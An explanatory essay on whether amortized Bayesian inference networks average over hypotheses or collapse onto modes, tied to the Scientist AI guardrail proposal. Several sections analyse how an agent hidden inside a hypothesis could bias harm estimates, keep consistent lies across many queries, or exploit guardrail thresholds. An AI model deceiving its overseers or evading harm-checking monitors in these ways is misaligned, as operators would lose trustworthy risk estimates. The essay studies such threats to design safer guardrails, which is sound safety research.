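# Do amortized inference networks average over the posterior or collapse onto modes?

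## What averaging over a posterior means and why a safety proposal relies on it

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which every possible explanation, or hypothesis, has a probability. New data raise some of these probabilities and lower others, and a prediction is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by probability. For most problems of any size, the exact calculation requires far too much computation, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. Such a network may average as intended, or it may give answers based on only one or a few hypotheses.

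*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. This safety proposal relies on averaging over the posterior, rather than collapsing onto modes, to keep the system from being confidently wrong about harm.

### Three theories about a pump

Suppose a pump at a waterworks has stopped three times in a month, and the operators want to know whether running it at full speed tonight would damage it. They have three theories about why it stopped: dips in the supply voltage, a worn bearing, or a fault in the control software. Before they look at the log of the stops, they give each theory a probability, its *prior*. Then they estimate how probable the log would be if that theory were true, which is the theory's *likelihood*. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and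 rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the log.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the log | Product | Posterior | Chance of damage tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dips | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Worn bearing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Software fault | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The last column holds what each theory predicts about tonight. To get a single answer, the operators average that column and let each theory count in proportion to its posterior probability:

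$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(h \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, h)$$

Here *D* is the data, *x* the question, *y* a possible answer, and *h* runs over the hypotheses. The left-hand side is called the *posterior predictive*, and computing it is called *marginalization*. For the pump it is 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.325. An operator who used only the most probable theory would report a risk of 2%, even though that theory has a probability of 0.50 and the next most probable has 0.45.

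The sum is an instance of the law of total probability. Potash (2026) points out in *Latent Coherence* that if a predictor violates this law, its answers depend on how someone breaks a question into parts.

There are rarely only three possible hypotheses. The bearing could be worn a little or a lot, and the voltage could dip at any hour and by any amount. If we plot all these variants with height as posterior probability, the ones that explain the log well form hills. Probability is low between the hills because a slightly worn bearing on a slightly unsteady supply would not stop the pump. Each hill is a *mode*, a region of hypotheses with locally high posterior probability.

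When there are too many hypotheses to list, nobody can do the sum by hand, and often a computer can't do it exactly either. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is when it rains. But finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over snow, sleet, a sprinkler that someone may have left on, and all their combinations. Older approximations such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one hypothesis to a neighboring one and records those it visits, can be very slow, partly because they have trouble crossing the low-probability regions between modes. *Amortized inference* moves the computation into training. A network trains once on many inference problems, then handles each new question in a quick pass.

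Such a network can be a *sampler*, which outputs hypotheses at random. A perfect sampler for the pump would output the worn bearing on about 45 calls in 100. The network can also be a *predictor*, which outputs a probability directly, here 0.325. We can approximate that number with a sampler by drawing many hypotheses and averaging their predictions. With 100 draws, the result would typically be within about three percentage points of 32.5%. With one draw, it would be 2%, 60% or 90%, none of which is close to the average.

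### The Scientist AI proposal

In their 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors worry about AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals. The usual ways of training these agents, by imitating people or by rewarding results, can give them unintended goals, such as self-preservation. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals in the world. It keeps no memory between questions and outputs only a probability.

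The design has two parts. A *world model* takes in observations and generates theories that explain them, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. Its prior favors short theories by halving a theory's probability for each additional bit of description. An *inference machine* takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Both parts are neural networks, and the world model can produce synthetic examples to train the inference machine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor design in which one Predictor answers either directly or by averaging over statements that a component called the Explainer proposes.

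The Scientist AI is intended partly as a guardrail for other AI systems. When another system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Much of this remains a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the underlying inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains, which networks much smaller than frontier models can write out.

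They argue for averaging with an example of two explanations that fit the data equally well, one predicting that an action is harmful and the other predicting no harm. A system that averages over both will report a substantial probability of harm. A system that has settled on one will report either near-certain harm or near-certain safety, depending on accidents of training.

They argue that ordinary training invites this accident. *Maximum likelihood*, the standard way to fit a network to data, seeks the network settings that make the observed data most probable. If many settings do so equally well, a network that puts all its probability on one explanation scores as well as one that spreads it over several. More data need not break the tie, as Bengio explains in the earlier post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Suppose that heat and wear always occur together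 in the pump's records. Wear may cause the heat, or heat may cause the wear, and both theories can match the records however long the records grow. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes, say by cooling the bearing, which is when an operator needs the prediction.

Bengio and colleagues draw the same contrast for training on rewards. If two strategies earn rewards of 10 and 9, a *reward maximizer* ends up using only the one worth 10. If both earned 10, it could settle on either. A system trained for *reward matching* uses each strategy in proportion to its reward, so it would use the strategies worth 10 and 9 about 53% and 47% of the time. In Scientist AI, the "reward" of a theory is its prior times its likelihood, so a generator that matches this reward samples from the posterior.

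Another advantage of the average is that it is unique. Given the prior and the data, each question has exactly one correct probability, unless the question assumes something impossible. A system that has reached the optimum of its training therefore has no freedom to let a hidden preference influence its answers, whereas a system that chooses one of several equally good theories has a great deal.

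An average can still be too permissive when the stakes are high, because a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1% that predicts certain catastrophe adds only one percentage point to the estimated risk. Bengio therefore describes a stricter rule that rejects an action if, for any single hypothesis, the joint probability of that hypothesis and the harm exceeds a threshold. For the pump, these joint probabilities are 0.01 for voltage dips, 0.27 for the worn bearing and 0.045 for the software fault. With a threshold of 0.04, either of the last two would be enough to keep the pump off. Like the average, this rule needs the full spread of hypotheses, because a hypothesis that the network has lost can neither raise the average nor trigger a rejection.

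### Theories that contain an agent

The worry is about theories in which an agent in effect writes the predictions and biases them to serve its own aims. It is harmless in itself for a theory to contain agents, and any decent theory of human affairs does, since people are agents.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this worry in 2016 about the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealized prior whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program *n* bits long has weight proportional to 2^(−*n*). To predict the next symbol in a sequence, one takes the programs that reproduce the sequence so far and adds up the weights of those that output each possible next symbol. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later post, lays out the argument step by step. Some very short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these.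 The beings may work out that somebody, somewhere, uses the output of simple programs to make decisions. They then have a motive to make their universe's output match that person's data until it has earned weight, and to falsify it when an important decision comes up.

The idea sounds outlandish, and the numbers behind it are guesses. The post estimates that specifying a suitable universe takes perhaps 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The 16 bytes would cover Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules), a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output. The post also roughly estimates that the observations preceding an important decision contain at least a million bytes. Any program that accounts for those observations has to be long, so the few bytes needed to specify a universe with inhabitants add little to its length.

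Bengio and colleagues respond to the threat briefly, with two arguments. The first is that a theory containing an agent with goals has a lower prior probability, because adding the agent to their world model of many small causal mechanisms requires a longer description. Ten additional bits cut the prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate hidden agenda would probably need many more than ten. The second is that a network with limited computation that uses some of it on a long-term plan for a takeover has less left for predicting the data, so the agentic theory should fit worse and have a lower likelihood.

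One can write the combined effect as an odds ratio. If an agentic theory *A* is *k* bits longer than an honest theory *B*, then

$$\frac{p(A \mid D)}{p(B \mid D)} = 2^{-k} \times \frac{p(D \mid A)}{p(D \mid B)}$$

If *k* = 10 and both theories fit the data equally well, the odds are 1 to 1,024. An average over the two theories would then give the agent's prediction a weight of about a tenth of a percent, and the safety case relies on this dilution. If the agent waits to deviate and meanwhile predicts exactly what the honest theory predicts, the likelihood ratio stays at 1. More data then cannot push the odds below 1 to 1,024, and the prior alone keeps the agent's weight low.

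The ten-bit calculation is convincing against a hidden agenda added to an otherwise honest theory, but much less so against Christiano's scenario. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers a similar objection, that a program which predicts well and later turns malign must be longer than one which simply predicts well. On that post's account, short rules give rise to simulated beings who arrive at the malign strategy by reasoning, so the strategy is not written into the program and adds no bits. The number of possible agentic theories also matters. There are 1,024 ways to add ten bits to a theory, and if every one encoded an agent, their combined prior would equal that of the honest theory. Presumably most encode nothing of the kind, but the penalty applies to each agentic theory separately, so we can infer little from it about their combined prior.

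The remaining reply, about accuracy and computation, looks stronger at first, but the protection it describes weakens as computing power grows. The universal prior penalizes a theory for the length of its description but not for its running time, even if the theory simulates a universe for billions of years. Scientist AI has a finite inference machine, which cannot run such a simulation and would therefore tend to underestimate how well the theory fits. This protection conflicts with the same paper's claim that more computing power brings the system closer to the exact posterior and makes it safer, because a system with more computation penalizes long-running theories less. In the limit, only the penalty on length remains.

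The dispute over the universal prior is unresolved. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses several ways the argument might fail. For example, the beings may be unable to control the simple output channels, or may decide that doing so is not worth the effort. In a later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a writer who had been slow to take the argument seriously gives it some credence but still has "many reservations". Bengio and colleagues leave the question open for their own design, writing that "more research is needed" to understand the threat.

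### Where the average can be lost

Even if the prior works as intended and honest theories hold nearly all the weight, a trained network has to preserve the posterior's spread in its output. The training target may already be narrower than the posterior. If the designers of a pump network squared the posterior probabilities before training on them, the probability of the software fault would fall from 5% to about half a percent, and a network that fitted this target perfectly would reproduce the narrowed distribution instead of the posterior.

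Even with the right target, the fit can miss modes. If a network can represent only one hill, some training objectives favor fitting it closely to the voltage dips over spreading it to cover the worn bearing too. Researchers call this *mode collapse*.

Training may also never reach a mode, a risk the 2025 paper acknowledges. Bengio considers missing modes the serious danger because they can make a system confidently wrong about harm, whereas a spurious hypothesis that predicts harm mostly makes it too cautious. Missing modes are also hard to notice. A network that gives the worn bearing almost no probability will almost never sample it, so checking the network's samples does not reveal the gap.

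Even if a sampler matches the posterior exactly, a user who takes a single draw does not get the average. Half the time the pump sampler returns the voltage dips, which imply a 2% chance of damage. An operator who acts on one draw will therefore run the pump on about half of all such nights, although the average risk of damage is almost one in three.

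## How much influence an agent-containing hypothesis gets from an average, a single draw or the most probable theory

Let ε be the posterior probability of a theory whose predictions serve the ends of an agent inside it. The remaining weight, 1 − ε, belongs to honest theories, and *b* is their average estimate of the probability that some action causes harm. If the agent's theory puts this probability at *a*, the posterior predictive is

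$$(1-\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon\,a = b + \varepsilon\,(a-b)$$

Since *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, the agent's theory can shift the average by at most ε, however intelligent the agent is.

Suppose the agent's theory has weight ε = 0.01 and every honest theory assigns a risk of 0.30. The agent wants the action to go ahead, so its theory assigns a risk of 0. The average is then 0.297, which an operator would hardly distinguish from 0.30.

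### One draw and ten draws

A sampler that draws one theory and reports its prediction returns 0 with probability 1% and 0.30 otherwise. The mean over many calls is still 0.297, so the agent's average influence is unchanged, but it is now concentrated in the 1% of calls where the agent determines the whole answer.

A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.10 would always block this action if it used the exact average, but would let it through one time in a hundred if it used a single draw.

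Averaging even a few draws helps a great deal. The agent's theory appears at least once in ten draws with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. When it does, it usually appears exactly once and lowers the answer to 0.27, still far above the threshold. The action is approved only if the theory appears in at least seven of the ten draws, which has a probability of about one in a trillion.

In the successor design to Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, the Explainer can sample several small sets of statements for one question. Averaging over these sets resembles the ten-draw case, but the arithmetic above applies only if the sets are independent samples with roughly the right weights. If the Explainer had collapsed, it would produce much the same set ten times, and the average would be no better than a single draw.

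People can also audit the samples. Bengio and colleagues expect an explicitly agentic explanation to appear in the Explainer's output, provided that the network can put it into words. With ten draws for each of 1,000 questions, a theory with a weight of 0.01 would appear about 100 times.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, using one draw for each. If it makes a fresh draw for every question, the agent's theory supplies about ten of the answers, at random. If it makes one draw at the start and reuses it, the agent's theory supplies all 1,000 answers with probability 1% and none with probability 99%. The expected number is ten in both cases.

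The two arrangements differ sharply if the agent's plan needs false answers to several particular questions. Suppose it needs five particular safety checks to miss a danger. With fresh draws, the agent's theory is drawn for all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. With one draw kept throughout, the probability is one in a hundred. Fresh draws also make a lie easier to catch, because an operator who gets a false answer of 0 and asks again will probably get 0.30. If one theory supplies every answer, the answers can all support the same lie.

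Bengio and colleagues build their safety argument around plans of this kind. They consider harms that require either very large underestimates of risk or many underestimates that are consistent with one another across many queries or users. They argue that predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare, and that training does not directly select for them.

Fresh draws are worse than a single kept draw when one wrong answer is enough to cause harm. If any of the 1,000 approvals could be catastrophic by itself, the agent's theory decides at least one of them with probability 99.996% under fresh draws, against 1% under the kept draw. Fresh draws disrupt long plans but make isolated failures almost certain, so they are not a general substitute for averaging over the posterior, which limits the agent's influence on each answer to ε.

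In the design of Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, but two identical calls give the same result, so it doesn't make a fresh draw for each question. If training has settled on the agent's theory, the same network weights are used for every question from every user, which makes collapse during training equivalent to drawing that theory once and never drawing again.

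### The most probable theory

A system could also use only the theory with the highest posterior probability. If a single honest theory has weight 0.99 and an agent has weight 0.01, the agent then has no influence. The answer is 0.30, slightly better than the answer from averaging.

In the second case, the agent's theory has a weight of 0.40 and sixty honest theories have a weight of 0.01 each. The agent's theory is the most probable, so the system reports a risk of 0, even though the honest theories together hold most of the weight. The table compares the methods in both cases, assuming a risk of 0.30 under every honest theory.

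| Method | Agent 0.01, one honest theory 0.99 | Agent 0.40, sixty honest theories 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.297 | 0.18 |
| One draw | 0.30, or 0 with probability 1% | 0.30, or 0 with probability 40% |
| Ten draws, averaged | Usually 0.30; at most 0.27 with probability 9.6% | Usually between 0.12 and 0.24 |
| Most probable theory | 0.30 | 0 |

Collapse onto the most probable theory can therefore eliminate an agent's influence or give it full control, depending on how the weight on honest theories is divided among them. That division may reflect little more than how the theories are listed. If the sixty honest theories describe sixty degrees of wear in the same bearing, they could be listed as one theory of weight 0.60, and the most probable theory would then be honest. The average is 0.18 either way.

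Using the most probable theory can also increase prediction error when no agent is involved. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that if the true theory has prior weight *w*, bounds on total prediction error tend to grow like log(1/*w*) for Bayesian averaging and like 1/*w* for the most probable theory. If *w* is 1/1,000, these are about 7 and 1,000, up to constant factors. Roughly speaking, hundreds of wrong theories may start with more prior weight than the true one, and each can be the most probable theory for a while until the data rule it out.

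### Where the ε bound gives little protection

An agent that wants to hide a risk can lower the honest estimate by at most the fraction ε, but that can still change a close decision. If ε is 1% and the threshold is 0.298, the honest estimate of 0.30 blocks the action, while the average of 0.297 allows it. The agent succeeds only when the honest estimate is barely above the threshold. Operators with a trustworthy upper limit on ε could compensate by lowering the threshold by that fraction.

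False alarms are harder to deal with. With 1% of the weight, the agent's theory can raise an estimate that should be near zero to about 0.01. If the harm is so grave that operators set the threshold at 0.001, this theory alone can block any action. The agent could then block every action except the one it prefers, which would give it considerable control over what happens.

The bound also depends on the agent's weight after the system has read the question. Suppose a question describes circumstances 50 times more probable under the agent's theory than under the honest ones. Odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, so the agent's weight rises from 0.01 to about 0.34 and the averaged risk falls to about 0.20. The simple formula for the posterior predictive leaves out this update. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that the formula assumes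 the theory and the question's context are independent given the data. This assumption is strong for a guardrail that answers questions worded by other people or AI systems.

The bound applies to any theory, including a correct one that conflicts with most of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging gives every member an equal vote, so if only a few predict harm, they are outvoted even when the correct member is among them. If the correct member of a committee of 100 is certain of harm and the others assign it zero probability, the average risk is 0.01.

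### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

The committee could adopt its members' highest estimate of harm. This estimate can't be lower than the correct member's, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The 2024 paper therefore takes plausibility into account. Its simpler rule selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and estimated harm, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. For the pump, the rule selects the worn-bearing theory and gives a risk of 0.60, compared with the average of 0.325.

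Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and estimated harm gives an estimate of harm at least as high as the true theory's. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories are identical, and that the true theory is on the list with a nonzero prior. Under these conditions the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product only if its estimate of harm is higher. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

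Observations stop being independent once a system's actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper's guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among those it keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true theory's.

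Suppose the pump's operators want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The smallest prior among their theories was 0.2, for the software fault, so α has to be below 0.01. All three theories meet that threshold, and the guardrail reports a risk of 0.90. With α at 0.10, the software fault is excluded and the reported risk falls to 0.60, but the guarantee no longer covers a software fault.

Under this rule, a theory that puts the risk at 0 cannot lower the maximum, so an agent that wants to hide a danger gains nothing by being on the list. Against the agent of weight 0.40 and its sixty honest rivals, an α of 0.01 keeps every honest theory and restores the estimate to 0.30. But at an α of 0.05, the guardrail drops every honest theory, since even the first has only 0.01 of a combined 0.41, and it reports the agent's 0. Any agent-containing theory that the guardrail keeps can also block any action by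 predicting certain harm.

The rule can also account for dangers that have not appeared in the data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm occurs with a theory about whether the system's instruments record harm. Both theories predict the same observations as long as the instruments work, so data collected during that time doesn't change their relative weight. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the instruments as harm, an AI system can then avoid tampering even if it has never happened before.

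The paper tests the guardrails in a simple game in which an agent collects reward by choosing among ten options in each of up to 25 rounds. The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a set limit. There are 1,024 possible theories of how an option's features determine its reward. Over 10,000 games, the guardrail based on the average prevented all explosions at low risk thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The cautious guardrail with α near 0 allowed few explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With middling values of α, the cautious guardrail did about as well as the one based on the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

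This result is disappointing for the cautious rule, especially since a 95% guarantee in this game would require an α below about 0.00005, near the end of the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because simple theories that fit any amount of data may still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might help. They also warn that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

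### Asking for help when the leading theories disagree

Cohen and colleagues use the same test for plausible theories in a system that learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

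For example, one leading model might assign probability 0.7 to running a pump and 0.3 to stopping it, while another assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then runs the pump with probability 0.4, stops it with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

A model could copy the demonstrator perfectly until a crucial moment and then predict a harmful action that the demonstrator would never take. An imitator that averaged over its models would take this action with probability ε. Under the minimum rule, that probability is zero, provided that the true model is among the leading ones. Because the true and false models disagree completely at that moment, the imitator asks the demonstrator. A single answer eliminates the false model, so the agent inside it loses all its weight at its first attempt.

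Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. They also prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often, and that events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound on such events tightens only slowly, however.

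The guarantees are very loose, because the bound on questions grows with 1/α³. With two actions, *w* at 0.01 and α at 0.001, the bound would permit a question at every step for more than four trillion steps. In practice, the imitator can do far better. In a toy example with about half a million models, it recommended restaurants to a travel agent's three clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. A client wanted a recommendation in only about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of those steps.

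Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The true model has to be among the hypotheses, which is often unrealistic, and someone has to choose α without knowing the true model's prior weight. The method also needs a demonstrator who can answer correctly at the crucial moment. For a forecast that no person can make reliably, there may be no such demonstrator, and a guardrail would have to withhold approval.

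## How the training objective makes a network cover modes or drop them

Averaging over hypotheses and acting on the most cautious plausible one both require a network that weights hypotheses roughly as the posterior does. An untrained network doesn't do this, so training adjusts it to reduce the *objective*, a number that measures how far its distribution is from the posterior. If the network can't match the posterior exactly, the choice of objective determines which errors remain.

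### Forward and reverse KL

Let *p* be the target distribution, here the posterior, and *q* the distribution of the network's outputs. The usual measure of mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Averaging over *p* gives the *forward KL*, and averaging over *q* gives the *reverse KL*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_h p(h)\log\frac{p(h)}{q(h)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_h q(h)\log\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}$$

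Both are zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

The posterior for the pump was 0.50 for voltage dips, 0.45 for a worn bearing and 0.05 for a software fault. Suppose a sampler never outputs the worn bearing and moves its probability to voltage dips, raising them to 0.95. In the forward KL, the bearing's term is 0.45 × log(0.45/0), which is infinite. In the reverse KL, the bearing's term is multiplied by *q*, which is zero, so it vanishes. Only the excess weight on voltage dips contributes to the reverse KL, which is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.50), or 0.61 nats.

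Now suppose the sampler makes the opposite mistake and gives 10% of its weight to a lightning strike, which is impossible given the log, scaling the three real candidates down by a tenth. The forward KL has no term for lightning, because *p* is zero there, so it is only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, while the reverse KL is infinite. This is why researchers call the forward KL *mass-covering* and the reverse KL *mode-seeking*.

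Papers differ in their notation, so it is safer to check which distribution the average runs over than to go by the letters. For example, *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training image generators, uses *q* for the target and *p* for the network, so its KL(*q*‖*p*) is the forward KL.

### Why variational posteriors use the reverse KL

The forward KL is an average over the posterior, and nobody can draw samples from the posterior at the start. The reverse KL is an average over the network's own samples, which are cheap. It still contains the unknown *p*(*h* | *D*), but Bayes' rule lets us replace this with *p*(*D*, *h*)/*p*(*D*), where *p*(*D*, *h*) is the prior times the likelihood:

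$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid D)\big) = \log p(D) - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D,h) - \log q(h)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}}$$

*Variational inference* fits a manageable distribution *q* to a posterior by maximizing the last term, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO. The evidence *p*(*D*) doesn't depend on *q*, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. Since the reverse KL is never negative, the ELBO is a lower bound on log *p*(*D*).

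For the pump, the products of prior and likelihood were 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, so the evidence is 0.20. Its logarithm, −1.61, is the maximum of the ELBO, though training never has to compute the evidence. A sampler that outputs only voltage dips has an ELBO of log 0.10, or −2.30, which is 0.69 below the maximum. The ELBO of one that outputs only the worn bearing is 0.80 below it. For the exact posterior, each theory's product divided by its posterior probability is 0.20, so the ELBO reaches its maximum.

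These gaps follow from how the reverse KL is calculated. If *q* matches the posterior's relative probabilities within a set of hypotheses with total probability *w*, and gives every other hypothesis zero probability, the reverse KL is −log *w*. Dropping a theory with a posterior probability of 1% therefore gives a reverse KL of −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. The objective provides almost no pressure to keep that theory, even if it is the only one that predicts a catastrophe. Putting all the weight on an agent-containing theory with a probability of 1% gives −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. This is a bad score, but it is finite, and a training run could get stuck there.

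### One bell curve for two hills

Suppose the hypotheses are values of a single number *x*, and the posterior has two hills:

$$p = 0.6\,\mathcal{N}(-3, 1) + 0.4\,\mathcal{N}(3, 1)$$

Here 𝒩(*m*, *v*) is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean *m* and variance *v*. The network can output only one Gaussian.

Minimizing the forward KL matches the Gaussian's mean and variance to those of *p*. The mean is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the variance is 1 + 9 − 0.36 = 9.64. The fitted curve covers both modes, but its peak is at −0.6, where the density of *p* is only about 6% of its maximum.

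Minimizing the reverse KL instead gives a curve very close to 𝒩(−3, 1), which misses 40% of the posterior and has a reverse KL of −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats. If training starts on the right, the curve can get stuck near 𝒩(3, 1), where the reverse KL is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats. To reach the better peak from there, it would have to cross the low-density region between the peaks or widen to cover it, and either would raise the reverse KL first.

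The *α-divergences* form a continuous range between the two:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1 - \sum_h q(h)^{\alpha}\, p(h)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

In the convention used in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), α-divergences approach the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. Some papers use the opposite convention. Kruszewski and colleagues tune α to train language models that prove theorems. In that field, reward training with a KL penalty also minimizes a reverse KL. The table gives the scores of the three fitted curves, including the one halfway between the forward and reverse KL.

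| Fitted curve | Forward KL | α = ½ | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.6, variance 9.64 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 𝒩(−3, 1) | 6.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 𝒩(3, 1) | 10.1 | 1.45 | 0.92 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. At α = ½, the wide curve still scores better than both narrow ones, but under the reverse KL it scores the worst of the three. The penalty for missing a mode completely is infinite only under the forward KL. It is finite for any α above 0, so a network trained with an intermediate objective can still drop a mode if covering it would incur a larger penalty.

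A mass-covering objective protects against missing a hill, but it doesn't guarantee a correct average. None of the three curves matches the posterior, and which one gives the best estimate depends on the question. If the chance of damage is 2% for negative *x* and 60% for positive *x*, the exact average is 25%. The wide curve gives 27%, while the narrow curves give 2% and 60%. If damage is instead certain when *x* lies between −1 and 1 and impossible elsewhere, the exact answer is 2.3%. Both narrow curves get this right, but the wide curve gives 25% because it puts a quarter of its weight in the valley.

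### Why collapse happens if the optimum is the posterior

In this example, the reverse KL leads to collapse because the network cannot output a mixture of two Gaussians with adjustable weights. If it could, the best fit under either objective would be *p* itself. More generally, if a network can represent the posterior exactly, both divergences have their only minimum there, at zero. Collapse therefore comes from a network that is too limited to represent the posterior, or from an optimization that stops before reaching it.

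Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that limited capacity is enough to make *q* drop modes. They study *mean-field* variational inference, in which *q* treats every coordinate of a hypothesis as independent of the others. If a posterior has one mode in the lower left corner of a square and another in the upper right, an independent *q* can cover both only by also giving weight to the two empty corners. With even splits, half of its weight lands in those corners, which makes the reverse KL very large. The best independent *q* therefore puts almost all its weight on one mode.

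The proof holds for any method that finds the optimum accurately, so better optimization can't help. When the modes are fully separate and the coordinates are independent within each mode, the best fit jumps from one mode to the other as the second mode's weight passes ½. If the posterior is split 51 to 49, the network then gives all its weight to the more probable mode.

In the same paper, Sheng and colleagues propose letting *q* rotate its axes. In the corner example, a turn of 45 degrees puts both modes on one axis. One coordinate can then have two peaks while the other has one, so *q* can cover both modes even though its coordinates are independent. Rotation improved coverage in their experiments, but they leave a general remedy for more than two modes to future work.

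Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) show in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* that collapse also occurs in networks with enough capacity. Their target has two Gaussian modes with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. They fit it with a *normalizing flow*, a network that bends a simple bell curve into a more complicated shape through reversible steps. The flow covered both modes when they were 5 standard deviations apart but collapsed onto one when they were 6.2 apart.

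They then replaced the flow with a mixture of two Gaussians, which can match the target perfectly, but the mixture also collapsed. In one run, one Gaussian settled on a target mode and the other's weight shrank to zero. In another run, they fixed the weights at their correct values, and both Gaussians moved to the same mode.

The two-hill example helps explain why such a state is stable. Once *q* sits on 𝒩(−3, 1), the ratio *q*/*p* is about 1/0.6 at nearly every sample. The gradient of the reverse KL depends on how this ratio differs between samples, and here it differs very little. The network has no samples near the other hill, so nothing in its training data indicates that it exists.

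Soletskyi and colleagues analyze this process mathematically for mixtures with fixed weights. Below a critical distance between the target modes, the collapsed states are unstable and training escapes from them. Above it, the outcome depends on where training starts. If the modes are very far apart, each fitted Gaussian moves to the mode it started closer to, so the mixture collapses whenever both start closer to the same mode. With random starting points, this would happen about half the time.

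### An experiment with both objectives

Much of this theory concerns a network fitted to one posterior. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compared the objectives for amortized inference, where one network reads a data set and outputs a distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. For the forward KL, they drew parameters from the prior, simulated data from them, and trained the network to assign those parameters a high probability given the data. For the reverse KL, they maximized the average ELBO over many data sets.

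The tasks were to estimate the mean of a Gaussian, the cluster centers of a Gaussian mixture, and the parameters of linear and nonlinear models for regression and classification. The networks output either a single Gaussian or a normalizing flow. The table shows results for networks that read the data with a transformer, on a mixture with two clusters in five dimensions. The prediction error measures how far data points lie from the nearest estimated cluster center. The last column measures how far the network's samples are from those of Langevin sampling, a slow Markov chain method whose samples serve as the reference posterior. Lower is better in both columns.

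| Training | Prediction error | Distance from reference posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, one Gaussian | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Forward KL, flow | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Reverse KL, one Gaussian | 0.49 | 2.98 |
| Reverse KL, flow | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| No training (draws from the prior) | 5.00 | 4.01 |

Networks trained with the reverse KL predict better here, but they are further from the posterior. The two cluster centers can be listed in either order, so the posterior has two mirror-image modes. Samples from the forward-KL flow switched between the two orders, while samples from the reverse-KL flow stayed in one. This collapse does not hurt prediction, because both orders describe the same clusters.

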